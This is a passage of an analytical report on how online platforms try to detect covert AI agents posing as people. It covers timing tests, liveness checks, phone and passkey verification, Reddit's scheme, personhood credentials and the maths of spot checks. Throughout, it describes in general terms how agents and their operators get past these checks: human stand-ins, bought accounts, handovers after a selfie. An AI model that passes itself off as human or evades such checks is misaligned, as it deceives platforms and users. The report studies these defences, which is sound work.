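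A specialised program, by contrast, can react too quickly. It can turn towards an opponent within a few milliseconds of the opponent appearing, faster than any person could react. Its timing may also be too regular. A human chess player recaptures a piece almost at once but thinks longer in a complicated position, so a player who takes two seconds over both kinds of move looks suspicious. The pattern of pauses is more informative than the average time, because a person and a program can easily have the same average.

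One very fast reaction is weak evidence of an AI agent, since human players also guess where an opponent will appear. Suppose lucky guesses make 1% of an honest player's reactions look impossibly fast. In a match with 50 encounters, that player has a 39% chance of at least one such reaction. Requiring five such reactions before flagging a player would reduce the chance to about one in 7,000. But a game with a million honest player-matches a day would still flag around 145 of them, and the real number could be much higher, because an experienced player knows the usual hiding places and repeatedly guesses right.

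A slower model can also direct a fast program, deciding every few seconds where to go and whom to attack while the program moves and aims. Reaction times then reveal the program, much as the detectors in Choudhary's experiment picked up the automation software and not the model. If the program's timing falls within the human range, the model's slowness may show only when it has to interpret something, such as a teammate's sudden change of plan. A late response to a teammate is poor evidence on its own, since many people mute the chat.

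A person who controls movement while a program aims can produce the same timing. Both this person and a covert agent break the rules of a ranked game, but a platform that wants to count agents would need evidence other than timing to tell them apart.

### Honest people who fail and real people who front for agents

A delay of one second on a video call may come from a face-swapping tool, a poor connection or a sign-language interpreter. In Firc's study, the median difference between a volunteer's fake and genuine sessions was about one second. The six volunteers were 24 to 51 years old and sat in daylight before a good camera, so the 11.1% rejection rate is weak evidence of how often someone with an old phone in a dark room would be rejected. The researchers excluded sessions that ran out of time and didn't record how many there were.

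Some people cannot do what a challenge asks. A person with facial paralysis may be unable to raise both eyebrows, a blind person may not see an instruction on the screen, and someone with a voice disorder may be unable to whisper. People speaking a second language may need several seconds to understand an unusual request. They may also write formal, textbook sentences, which judges like those in Finland could mistake for a machine's.

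A fair test therefore needs alternatives, but an agent's operator can request them too. If a platform lets deaf users replace a voice call with a text chat, an agent can use that option, and models already pass for people in text. Demanding medical proof would be intrusive and would shift the problem to checking documents. A platform could offer a choice of several physical tasks on video, with written instructions and no strict time limit. This would accommodate more people without relying on text alone, but it would lose most of the evidence from timing.

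Live tests offer almost no protection against a real person who stands in for an agent. The FBI warned in July 2025 that helpers attend virtual interviews on behalf of North Korean IT workers. An operator could similarly hire someone to answer a platform's call before an agent resumes control. In a Gartner survey reported by People Matters, 6% of job candidates admitted to interview fraud, such as posing as another person or having someone pose as them. The stand-in can also stay on the call and read out a model's answers. Follow-up questions may slow him down, but his face and voice are real, so a pass is the correct result for a liveness check.

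## Verifying that a person stands behind an account

A platform that can't recognise an agent by talking to it can require a phone, a passport or an iris scan. An agent has none of these, but its operator can supply them. Verification therefore mainly limits how many accounts one operator can run. It is much weaker against someone who opens a single account, passes the check and then lets an agent run it.

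| Method | Shows that a person is present? | Limits each person to one account? | What the platform learns | Cost to the user | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | No, only access to a number | No | The number | Little for anyone with a phone | Sellers offer throwaway numbers for cents |
| Payment card | No | Weakly | Usually a name and card details | A fee, or just having a card | Virtual cards; profitable abuse covers the fee |
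| Passkey | Probably, at that moment | No | Nothing about identity | A suitable device | One person can unlock many accounts |
| Document with selfie and liveness check | Yes, unless the images are fake | Only if someone keeps a record of used documents | Often name, face and date of birth | Several minutes and some privacy | Forged or purchased images |
| Iris or other biometric enrolment | At enrolment | Yes, within one system | Possibly nothing about identity | A trip to a scanner | Few people have enrolled |
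| Government digital identity | When the state first checked the person | Depends on the design | Anything from a full identity to nothing | Free in the EU | Excludes people without one |
| Personhood credential | At enrolment | One credential per issuer | Only that the holder is a person | Depends on the issuer | Holders can lend or sell it |

A personhood credential may itself start with an iris scan or a government document. It differs from other forms of verification in how little the holder discloses when using it.

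### Phone numbers and payment cards

Most platforms text new users a code because they assume that few people have many phone numbers, but anyone can now buy temporary access to a number. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of this access for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* explains that many fake accounts come from "SIM farms".

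According to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), one verification cost an average of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, and 12 cents for Amazon. The messaging apps WhatsApp and Telegram cost more, apparently because other users can see the phone number. Researchers collected these prices from four sellers over a year. They also compared prices on eight platforms before 61 national elections and found rises only for Telegram and WhatsApp, which suggests that some buyers there have political aims. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

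At 10 cents each, phone checks for 10,000 accounts on X would cost an operator $1,000. Prices vary by seller and country. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) gives a price of 31 cents for a phone number that worked on X in October 2026, but less than one cent for TikTok. Even at 31 cents each, the checks would cost $3,100, which is less than the $4,200 cost of paying people to sit through a five-minute interview for each account.

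Some sites charge a subscription or check for a valid payment card. Adler and colleagues object that fees are hardest on people with low incomes, and that people can use virtual cards to get around card checks. Fees also do little to deter profitable abuse such as ticket resale.

### Documents and selfies

Passports are harder to get in bulk than phone numbers. In a typical document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie or short video, and software compares the two faces. These checks share the weaknesses of live video tests. AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person with a matching document. Adler and colleagues note that fraudsters can also buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

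A document check can limit the number of accounts only if someone keeps a record of which documents have already been used. Reddit, for example, uses the company Persona to check some users' ages. According to a news item published by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, Reddit keeps only the result and the date of birth, and Persona says it does not see what users do on Reddit. This is good for privacy, but Reddit can't tell from the result and date of birth alone whether someone has used one passport to verify ten accounts.

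Outsourcing the check can also concentrate sensitive data in one company. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites a study of US states that require age checks, in which one provider served more than 60% of the sites that verified their visitors. The provider often required a photo of the user's face, a government ID and the name of the site. A leak of these records could link people's legal names to the sites they visited.

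### What a passkey proves

A passkey reveals much less. When a user creates one, the device generates a pair of matching keys and gives the site the public key. At each later login, the site sends a random number. The user unlocks the device with a touch, a face scan or a PIN. The device then signs the number with the private key, and the site checks the signature. The face scan stays on the device, and the signature shows only that the device accepted whoever unlocked it.

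Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, argued in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026) that Face ID and Touch ID require a human to touch or look at something, which "gets you pretty far". This helps against programs running on rented servers, which can't touch a sensor. But once a person has passed the check, an agent in the same browser can keep posting for as long as the login lasts.

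A passkey doesn't show that its owner has only one account. The device normally creates a separate key for each account, and the site can't tell from the keys that the accounts have the same owner. At ten seconds per unlock, one person could pass the check for 50 accounts in about eight minutes.

### Reddit's scheme

On March 25, 2026, Reddit announced that it would label permitted automation and check suspicious accounts. Developers register their programs, which then carry an "App" label. From March 31, the label had two versions, one for programs built on Reddit's developer platform and one for other permitted automation, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit also started notifying the owners of accounts it had itself identified as apps, and encouraged people to use separate accounts for automation and personal posts.

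Separate accounts would avoid a problem described in PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). A moderator who writes every post by hand but runs a script for repetitive tasks could receive the label, because the account shows signs of automation. Huffman acknowledged this and said Reddit would try to distinguish fully automated accounts from those where a person keeps meaningful control.

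Reddit asks an account to prove that a person is behind it only if the account looks automated, which CEO Steve Huffman described as "rare". Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit started with passkeys and Face ID and was considering World ID, which relies on iris scans. Huffman prefers outside services that never tell Reddit who the user is and never learn the user's Reddit name. Government ID is the last resort, used where the law requires it.

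Reddit's scheme doesn't restrict AI-written text, although individual communities can ban it. A person who pastes every comment from a chatbot is therefore within the sitewide rules. Huffman called AI-written text "annoying" but expects it to become part of how people communicate. Novaknown points out that the Zurich accounts on r/changemyview would have passed the new check, because each had a researcher behind it. Reddit might never have checked them, since it checks only the accounts it flags.

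Checking only suspicious accounts still has an advantage over banning them. Suppose Reddit ran the detector from the earlier example on a million accounts, 10,000 of them agents. The detector would flag 9,500 agents and 9,900 people. If 2% of the flagged people can't or won't use a passkey, and operators unlock a device for half of the flagged agents, the check would block 4,750 agents and 198 people. Banning every flagged account would block all 9,500 agents, but also all 9,900 people.

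| | Ban every flagged account | Ask every flagged account for a passkey |
|---|---|---|
| Agents stopped | 9,500 | 4,750 |
| People wrongly stopped | 9,900 | 198 |
| Precision | 49% | 96% |
| Recall | 95% | 47.5% |

The passkey check does far less harm to honest users, but it lets half of the flagged agents back in. If Reddit then treated a pass as proof of humanity, those 4,750 agents would be better protected than before they were flagged. The shares in this example are guesses, and Reddit has not published the real ones. Reddit says it removes about 100,000 accounts a day, but that figure doesn't show how many it misses. PPC Land notes that these removals are a long-standing operation, not a result of the new scheme.

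Users raised two objections that the scheme doesn't fully address. One user had lost an Instagram account after being wrongly flagged, couldn't recover it even by submitting videos of herself, and found no human to appeal to. Others worried about malicious reports. Reddit plans to use comments that accuse an account of being a bot as evidence, so a hostile group could trigger checks on people whose views it dislikes. Huffman described no specific safeguard against this in his announcement.

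In October 2026, Reddit said it would also require people to log in before they can browse. A main reason is to prevent unauthorised scraping, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). A login makes readers easier to count and block, but creating an account doesn't prove that its owner is human.

### How a personhood credential works

A passport is scarce but reveals too much, while a passkey reveals almost nothing but isn't scarce. Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials to get scarcity and privacy together. They describe a class of systems and do not recommend a particular product. In outline, a credential works as follows:

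1. **Enrolment.** An issuer, such as a government or a private organisation, checks that the applicant is a person. At some point this must involve the physical world, for example an appearance in person or a passport that its holder once had to collect.
2. **One credential per person.** The issuer checks that the applicant does not already have one of its credentials, then puts the new one on the applicant's device. Credentials expire or require a fresh check from time to time, which limits the use of stolen and borrowed ones.
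3. **Proof without disclosure.** When a forum asks for proof, the device produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical demonstration that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the user holds a valid credential from this issuer. The forum sees neither the credential nor the user's name.
4. **A separate pseudonym for each service.** The device also gives the forum a pseudonym that belongs to this credential and this forum. The same credential always produces the same pseudonym there, so the forum notices if someone tries to register twice. A shop would receive a different pseudonym, and the two could not match them even if they compared records with the issuer.

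AI progress doesn't directly weaken this design, because an agent still can't turn up at an office or forge a sound cryptographic signature. The separate pseudonyms also make bans more effective, because the holder of a suspended account can't return to the forum with the same credential, even though the forum never learns who that person is.

Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but a person may hold credentials from several issuers. Adler and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a single worldwide issuer would have too much power. It also lets one person open more accounts. If a forum accepts three issuers and allows two accounts per credential, one person can have six accounts. That may be too many for a vote, but it would still severely restrict somebody who now runs thousands.

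### How many people have one

The largest system of this kind is World, formerly Worldcoin. Its users look into a device called an Orb, which scans their irises, and can then prove online that they are unique people without giving a name. By World's own count, about 18 million people had done this by spring 2026. It had announced six million sign-ups in July 2024. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026) compares the 18 million with the project's goal of one billion. It attributes the slow growth partly to people's reluctance to hand over biometric data and the need to visit an Orb.

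World raised $52 million in July 2026 to expand its use on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In October it offered its identity app in more than 150 countries, but users still need an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). App downloads are therefore a poor measure of how many people can pass the check.

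A large forum still couldn't require World ID from everyone. Reddit had 121 million daily users at the end of 2025, and everyone in World's count would make up only about 15% of that number, even if they all used Reddit daily. Older projects are far smaller. Proof of Humanity had roughly 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena had several thousand.

The European Union's digital identity wallets could reach many more people. EU rules require every member state to offer residents a free wallet by December 2026, and the identity data in it must be unique within that state. However, Porcelli found that the wallets do not yet provide what a forum needs most, a limit on how many pseudonyms each person can use there. A wallet can create a pseudonym for a particular site, but under the current design a user may hold several, delete them and create new ones. A banned user could therefore come back, and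 one person could appear as many. The EU's technical documents list a limit on pseudonyms as a requirement for later.

Any website that asks a wallet for proof must register with the authorities. Porcelli proposes putting one registered issuer between the wallet and the sites so that the sites don't have to register. The issuer checks the wallet and signs a fixed number of random tokens, which the user's browser has disguised so that the issuer can't recognise them later. The browser spends one token each time it starts a session on a site. If a site accepts several issuers and issuer *i* grants *k*ᵢ tokens in a given period, one person can pose as at most Σ*k*ᵢ visitors there. This limit holds only if the issuers are honest and each person has only one pseudonym per issuer. Today's wallets don't enforce the one-pseudonym rule.

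These tokens are more private than a lasting pseudonym, but less useful to a moderator. Two tokens from the same person look unrelated, so the site can end an abusive session but can't refuse that person for the rest of the period. This hardly matters for reading a newspaper, but a forum with bans or votes needs to recognise its members. Porcelli agrees that comments and votes would require the kind of pseudonyms Adler and colleagues describe.

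### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

The main privacy fear is that somebody will connect what people post with who they are. A well-designed credential prevents much of this, because its cryptography leaves the issuer and the site with no records they could match. But it doesn't hide the user's network address or browser fingerprint, which a site can still use for tracking. Adler and colleagues also warn that a dishonest site could trick users into uploading an ID by pretending that their credential needs renewal. People who don't trust the cryptography may decide not to post, and a forum loses their contributions even if their fear is mistaken.

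Exclusion is harder to solve. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Porcelli's design would shut out people from outside the EU and anyone without a suitable device. Adler and colleagues say that issuers can offer several ways to enrol, and that sites can reserve credentials for extra features instead of requiring them for basic access.

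That reply depends on verification staying voluntary in practice. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that readers may discount posts by people who choose not to verify. Once most honest members of a forum have a badge, people without one start to look suspicious, and readers may mistake a dissident with good reasons to avoid any registration for a bot. A government could exploit this by denying credentials to its critics.

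Issuers also have power over people who already hold credentials. In Porcelli's design, a state that revoked someone's digital identity would prevent that person from getting new tokens, although unused tokens would work until the end of the period. A corrupt issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, open software, minimal data collection and a choice of issuers. A choice of issuers probably offers the best protection against a hostile one, but each additional issuer lets every operator open more accounts, and a single careless issuer weakens the protection of every site that accepts it.

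World illustrates why the issuer's interests matter. It has its own cryptocurrency, and Adler and colleagues caution in their paper that a link to a cryptocurrency can complicate an issuer's relationship with its users. Several governments have restricted or investigated World over its handling of data, and some later lifted their restrictions. Sam Altman co-founded both the company that developed World and OpenAI, where two of the paper's lead authors worked. Adler and colleagues say they do not endorse World or any other system.

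### Buying and renting accounts

Even a perfect enrolment process can't stop people from selling what they receive. The cheapest accounts have passed no serious check. On November 2, 2026, Novaknown found new Reddit accounts for 9.3 cents each at one seller, and accounts registered in 2022 for 55.5 cents. The older accounts cost about six times as much, presumably because communities trust them more and spam filters are less likely to flag them.

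If Reddit later suspected such an account and asked for a passkey, the new owner could pass by unlocking his own phone. The check would correctly confirm that a person is behind the account, but that person would not be the one who opened it four years earlier.

Renting somebody's verified identity should cost more, because each person has only a few to offer. No good price index exists yet. The closest figure is a median of $25, from a study by Mehta (cited by Porcelli) of a marketplace where AI agents offer to pay human workers for tasks that include credential fraud and getting around login checks.

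| What an operator pays for | Price for one | Price for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New Reddit account | $0.093 | $930 |
| Phone verification for X | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Reddit account registered in 2022 | $0.555 | $5,550 |
| Human help at the median price in Mehta's study | $25 | $250,000 |

The last row is only a rough guide to the price of a rented credential, since it covers various tasks. If it is close, a strict limit per person would make mass spam unprofitable. The limit would not deter a broker who earns $100 per ticket, or a government that wants fifty convincing accounts and can get them for $1,250.

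Idena shows how far account rental can go. Its members proved they were human by taking tests at the same time, so that nobody could take more than one. Ohlhaver and colleagues, as summarised by Porcelli, found that many members belonged to hidden pools, whose operators ("puppeteers") sometimes paid members to hand over their keys. In May 2022, 23 operators held roughly two fifths of all Idena accounts, and possibly more. The tests may have ensured that each account had a different person behind it, but a small group still decided what many of those accounts did.

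Adler and colleagues warned of similar "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them to AI systems. They argue that this becomes worthwhile mainly when one credential can verify unlimited accounts. Expiry dates also help, because the operator must go back to the seller for each renewal. Porcelli mentions two stronger deterrents that are still theoretical. One reveals a token's owner after too many uses, and the other makes selling risky by letting the buyer steal the seller's secret. Both would probably make honest users nervous too, since a stolen phone or a software fault could have the same consequences.

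### What verification cannot bind

These methods all link a person to an account, some more firmly than others, but none links the person to what the account does next. Adler and colleagues describe someone who verifies a dating profile and then lets an AI agent run a scam through it. They add that a site that forbids this would have to look for signs of automation after sign-up, such as an account active at all hours.

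Porcelli accepts the same limit as part of the design. A program that spends its owner's tokens looks exactly like the owner, and he wants people to be free to use such programs. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes the tools World introduced in October 2026 to verify AI agents. These tools can help a shop that accepts declared agents, but the operator of a covert agent can use the ordinary proof of personhood instead.

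How useful this verification is depends on what the platform is trying to protect. A reliable limit on accounts per person gives an exchange most of what it needs, provided that few people rent theirs out, but it doesn't help a chess site discover who is cheating.

A forum can use credentials to limit the volume of posts. If it allows each verified person 20 posts a day, an operator with one credential can publish 20 posts a day through an agent, whereas 10,000 unverified accounts with the same allowance could publish 200,000. The limit prevents mass posting even when moderators can't tell who wrote a post, but it doesn't help a member who replies to one of those 20 posts believing that a person wrote it.

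## What a spot check can and cannot establish

A check at sign-up doesn't show who runs an account a month later, so a platform may want to test accounts again while they are in use. Testing every session would be expensive and annoy honest users, so the usual compromise is a spot check, such as a selfie request or a puzzle, in a small sample of sessions. Passing one check shows only that whoever answered could pass at that moment. Repeated checks on the same account can reveal much more, but only under conditions that covert agents often break.

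### The sampling formula

Suppose a platform checks each session with probability *c*, and a check catches an agent with probability *d*. The platform then catches the agent in any one session with probability *cd* and misses it with probability 1 − *cd*. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one catch in *n* sessions is

1 − (1 − *cd*)ⁿ

If a platform checks 2% of sessions (*c*) and each check detects an agent 60% of the time (*d*), the chance of catching an agent in any one session is only 1.2%. Over 200 sessions (*n*), the chance of at least one catch is about 91%, with just four checks on average. An account that logs in six or seven times a day reaches 200 sessions in a month. Accounts that post some spam and disappear are much less likely to be caught, since the chance over ten sessions is only 11%.

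Anti-doping researchers make similar calculations. *Anti-doping systems in sports are doomed to fail* (Hermann and Henneberg, 2014) estimates that a single random test has a 2.9% chance of exposing an athlete who dopes once a week, assuming that a test detects 40% of doping and that the substance stays detectable for 48 hours. With 12 tests a year, it estimates a 33% chance of detecting continuous doping. Twelve independent tests at 2.9% each would give about 30%.

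### When a person answers the check

The value *d* = 60% applies only if the agent faces every check itself. If a person takes over for 95% of checks and always passes, *d* falls to 5% of 60%, or 3%. The chance of catching the agent at least once in 200 sessions then falls from 91% to about 11%. To get back to 91%, the platform would have to check 40% of sessions instead of 2%, which means 80 checks per account instead of four.

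A handover between a person and an AI agent leaves even less evidence than doping, where the banned substance stays in the body for hours or days. A selfie taken at noon does not show who was in control at 12:05.

Delivery apps have long dealt with drivers who hand their accounts to other people. An approved driver rents his account to someone who hasn't passed the background check, then takes the selfie whenever the app asks for one. DoorDash used to request selfies before or after a shift, when the two could easily meet or the owner might still have the phone. According to ABC News' *DoorDash steps up driver ID checks after traffic safety complaints*, the company began asking some drivers for a selfie immediately after a delivery. The owner would then have to be nearby or find a way to answer remotely.

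This remedy is weaker against AI agents, because the operator doesn't have to travel. Someone running 100 accounts with 200 sessions a month each would face about 400 checks a month, which would take a little over an hour at ten seconds per passkey unlock. A short deadline makes the checks harder to pass, since the operator must be available whenever an agent is active. It's also fairly reasonable during an active session, because an honest user should be there too. But people leave pages open while they cook or answer the door, so a missed deadline should lead to another check before any penalty.

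Some platforms openly allow one person to pass the identity check and another to do the work. Deliveroo lets its British riders use substitutes, but its *How do I complete the identity check?* tells account holders to take the video selfie themselves because this "proves you remain in control of the account". The selfie shows only that the account holder was available to take it, so the owner of an account run by an AI agent could pass in the same way.

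### Agents that pass every time

The formula also assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching the agent. A detector with 60% recall might catch any given agent in 60% of checks, or it might always catch the same 60% of agents and never the other 40%. Its average recall in a laboratory test would be 60% in both cases, but in the second, repeating the check would not catch any more agents.

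The table shows the chance of at least one catch when the platform checks 2% of sessions.

| Sessions | Each check has a fresh 60% chance | A person answers 95% of checks | 40% of agents always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45% | 3% | 38% |
| 200 | 91% | 11% | 59% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 45% | 60% |

Real failures seem to cluster by product. Six of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested against Cloudflare's free controls completed the tasks. Retesting those six against the same controls would probably have produced similar results. Likewise, Westwood's survey agent passed 99.8% of attention checks, so adding more checks would hardly help a survey panel.

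Adding a second detector helps only if it misses different agents from the first. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, two neural networks misclassified 39.1% and 34.5% of agent sessions as human. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same session 13.5% of the time. If the first network also missed every session the second missed, that figure would be 34.5%. Neither network was trained on agent sessions, so their errors probably overlapped a good deal.

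The online role-playing game RuneScape had a version of this problem with scripted bots. Its developer, Jagex, interrupted players with "random events", partly to hinder people who used macros (programs that repeat a task such as mining). According to the RuneScape Wiki, players who regularly completed the events met them less often, but many macros could solve them. A macro that regularly solved the events therefore faced fewer checks than an honest player who ignored them. Jagex eventually removed the events.

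A platform can catch more agents by combining tests that rely on different evidence, such as pointer movement and account history. If 40% of agents always pass the first test, 40% always pass the second, and the two groups are independent, only 16% pass both. In practice the overlap is probably larger, because an operator who is careful about one kind of evidence may be careful about the other. An operator can also defeat several live tests at once by handing control to a real person, who passes all of them.

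### What repeated checks do to honest users

An honest user with 200 sessions a month gets about four checks. If each check has a 1% false positive rate and the errors are independent, the platform wrongly flags 3.9% of these users every month. Over a year, it would flag 38% of them at least once.

Repeating a spot check raises recall but lowers precision. On a platform with a million accounts, 1% of them agents, checking every account once would flag 6,000 agents and 9,900 people, for a precision of 38%. Checking each account four times would flag about 9,700 agents and 39,000 people, and precision would fall to 20%.

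The platform could act only on accounts that fail at least two of the four checks. It would then flag about 8,200 agents and fewer than 600 people, and precision would rise to 93%. But this works only if an honest person who fails once is no more likely than anyone else to fail again.

*Engineering Safety with Uber's Real-Time ID Check* (Sachdeva, Kovalev and Bajaj, 2017) describes a system that asked randomly chosen drivers for a selfie and compared it with their profile photo. Well over 99% of drivers passed, and most of the mismatches came from unclear profile photos. A driver with a blurred profile photo will keep failing until he replaces it, so requiring two failures before the platform acts gives him little protection. The platform needs to find out why he failed, or offer him a different kind of test, before it counts a second failure as evidence.

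The engineers also had to make the check usable. They rejected voice recognition partly because music and traffic interfered with it and it would have been impractical for drivers with speech impairments. They brightened the screen so selfies would work in dark car parks, and used the phone's GPS to tell drivers in moving cars to pull over first. A game that freezes the screen for a check during a fight would cause a similar but less dangerous problem.

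### When to check

Platforms can also choose the moment of a check, which determines how much of an account's activity it covers.

| When | What it covers | What it misses | Cost in privacy | Cost in friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At sign-up | Who opened the account | A later sale, rental or handover | One disclosure, sometimes of an identity document | Falls on everyone, before they have used the site |
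| At random | A sample of all sessions | Most sessions, and agents whose owner answers | Repeated disclosures by people under no suspicion | Interrupts honest users without warning |
| On suspicion | Accounts that look automated | Agents that look normal | Needs background monitoring of everyone | Low for most, high for people with unusual habits |
| At the moment of value | A prize, payout or vote | How the account reached that point | Can be high, but for few people | Delays something the user wants |
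| Throughout a session | Everything the account does on the site | A person who copies a model's answers | Highest, since it records all behaviour | Almost none until a wrong flag |

Checks triggered by suspicion, like Reddit's, save honest users a lot of trouble. But they can't find agents that raise no suspicion, however good the follow-up test is. If 30% of agents never trigger a check, recall can't exceed 70%. Random checks reach these agents too, but most of the effort goes into checking honest users.

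Anti-doping agencies face the same choice. Lauritzen and Solheim (2024), in *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport*, recommend separating tests meant to deter from tests meant to detect. They argue that widespread testing may discourage doping, but that an agency that wants to catch dopers should use tips, performance data and past results to choose whom to test. From 2012 to 2019, the number of samples taken worldwide rose by 35%, while positive findings rose by only 6%. Lauritzen and Solheim suggest that more testing may have deterred athletes, but the figures would also fit if the extra tests had been given to the wrong people.

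A check made when an account does something valuable, such as voting or collecting a payout, covers little activity but can make the agent's operator lose a lot. It works best when the valuable act itself happens under the check. A forum can ask for a passkey immediately before a vote, though this doesn't show who chose how to vote. A tournament can supervise its final games, as some chess organisers do. A check at payout is weaker because the agent has already done the work and its operator will readily appear to collect the money, but it can still reveal one person collecting for many accounts.

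Payout checks are also predictable, so the operator knows exactly when he has to be present. A platform could reduce this advantage by adding random checks in the weeks before the payout check.

Continuous monitoring is the only one of the five that might catch the handover. If an account's typing or pointer movement changes abruptly just after the user passes a selfie check, someone or something else may have taken over. But the user may also have moved from a phone to a laptop, started dictating or let a sister use the computer. Continuous monitoring also collects far more personal data than a selfie every few weeks.

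People whose income depends on passing these checks have good reason to ask how they work. In Privacy International's *Time to deliver answers*, twelve organisations ask Just Eat Takeaway, Uber and Deliveroo to publish a register of the algorithms they use to manage workers and to explain the main reasons behind each automated decision. Explaining a bot check could help a bot's operator as well as an honest user. A platform could still tell a user that a photo didn't match without revealing which pointer movements looked suspicious.

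### Uber's audit programme

Uber has described a programme that combines most of these timings. It targets drivers and couriers who share accounts with other people, not AI agents, but both involve someone who passes a check and then lets another party work. Uber's *Strengthening our processes to verify driver and courier identity in the US* (2025) sets out the following checks:

- At sign-up, Uber checks identity documents, Social Security numbers and profile photos. It also looks for information, documents and photos connected to accounts it has already closed.
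- Drivers regularly have to take a selfie, at varying times "to avoid predictability". The request may come when they go online or between trips.
- Signs of sharing, such as several devices linked to one account, can trigger more frequent selfies.
- A customer who sees a different person from the one in the app can report it, and the driver must then verify again.
- A mismatch blocks the account temporarily. Trained staff review suspected fraud before Uber takes action on the account, and a driver can contest a deactivation.

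In 2025, Uber also asked every active driver and courier in the United States to verify again. This would catch some old accounts that had passed to someone else, if the original owner was no longer willing to help.

To limit the loss of privacy, Uber lets drivers in Britain choose whether software or a human reviewer compares their photos, and it deletes biometric data from the check within 24 hours. A forum that checks for agents could offer the same choice, although pseudonymous members may object more to a human reviewer than to software.

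The announcement doesn't give the number of shared accounts the American checks catch. DoorDash said it was checking more than 150,000 drivers a week but declined to estimate how many used shared accounts, ABC News reported. If DoorDash's checks had a 1% false positive rate, they would wrongly flag about 1,500 honest drivers a week, so the number of drivers who fail would be a poor measure of success on its own.

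Outside evidence suggests that many shared accounts remain in use despite the checks. In CBS News' *Who's really at your door?* (2026), reporters in California placed test orders and found that one driver in four didn't match the photo in the app. The sample was eight deliveries, according to The Rideshare Guy, so the true share could be from 3% to 65%. A survey by TransUnion, which sells identity checks, found that one in four gig workers had rented or sold access to an account (Biometric Update). Neither figure measures how common sharing would be without the checks.

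British ministers complained in June 2025 that account sharing continued even though delivery companies had acted against thousands of accounts. Just Eat then agreed to check faces daily instead of monthly, according to the government's *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working*. Daily checks make renting an account more difficult because the owner has to be available every day. They are a much smaller burden for the owner of an AI agent who is at home with a phone and can take the selfie.

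### Audits as deterrence

An audit can work without catching every cheat if the risk of being caught deters enough of them. Hermann and Henneberg estimate that catching all doping would take 16 to 50 tests per athlete a year, at a cost of about $25,000. Lauritzen and Solheim consider this unaffordable and ethically questionable, and they cite the argument that anti-doping depends mainly on deterrence.

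Economists and mathematicians study this situation as an "inspection game". *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the standard version. A cheat gains *g* but incurs a penalty *p* if an inspector is watching, so cheating becomes a net loss when the probability of inspection exceeds *g* ÷ *p*. An inspector spends *k* on each inspection and earns *r* for each cheat she catches, so inspecting yields a net gain only when the share of cheats exceeds *k* ÷ *r*.

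Suppose an agent's owner gains $10 from cheating in a match and loses $50 if caught. Inspecting a match costs the platform $2, and catching a cheat is worth $20 to it. In equilibrium, the platform inspects 20% of matches and 10% of players cheat. If the penalty rises to $100, the platform inspects only 10% of matches, but 10% of players still cheat. The harsher penalty makes inspections less necessary, so the platform cuts them back until cheating is as profitable as before.

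Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated finite groups whose members copied more successful peers, and found that high penalties could eliminate cheating. But when inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty no longer mattered. If cheating started out rare, inspecting wasn't worthwhile, so the inspectors stopped and cheating took over. A forum with three volunteer moderators and a million members may be closer to this case, although moderators may keep looking even if they rarely find anything.

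A platform can avoid the problem by committing to a rate of checking in advance. Software set to check 2% of sessions will keep doing so however few agents it finds, so a higher penalty deters more operators. *Audit Games* (2013) models a defender, such as a hospital auditing staff access to health records, who announces the inspection odds and the punishment. Harsh punishment also harms the defender, and on a platform this harm would include honest people losing their accounts. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) extends the idea to many different agents and compares audit probabilities to road tolls, which change what each driver finds worthwhile.

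The commitment shouldn't be a fixed number of inspections that the other side can count. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyses an inspector with fewer inspections than time periods. Suppose a tournament has ten rounds and one inspection, which always catches a cheat, and the penalty equals the gain from cheating. Under his formula, the organiser inspects the first round with probability 1/11, the second with probability 1/10 if the inspection is still unused, and so on. The inspection falls in one of the first nine rounds 82% of the time, and a player who waits for it can cheat safely afterwards. If each round instead has the same independent chance of inspection, the risk never disappears, but an unlucky honest player may face several inspections.

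Spot checks deter an operator only if *cdL* exceeds his gain per session, where *cd* is the chance of catching him in a session under the sampling formula and *L* is what he loses if caught. When *cd* is 1.2%, *L* must be more than 83 times the gain. If a person answers 95% of the checks for the agent, *L* must be more than about 1,700 times the gain.

Cheap replacement accounts make such losses hard to impose. A new Reddit account cost 9.3 cents in November 2026. If a ban costs the operator nothing else, the expected loss is about a tenth of a cent per session, so an agent that earns even one cent per session is worth running. Losing a $25 credential would raise the expected loss to 30 cents, or to 1.5 cents with handover.

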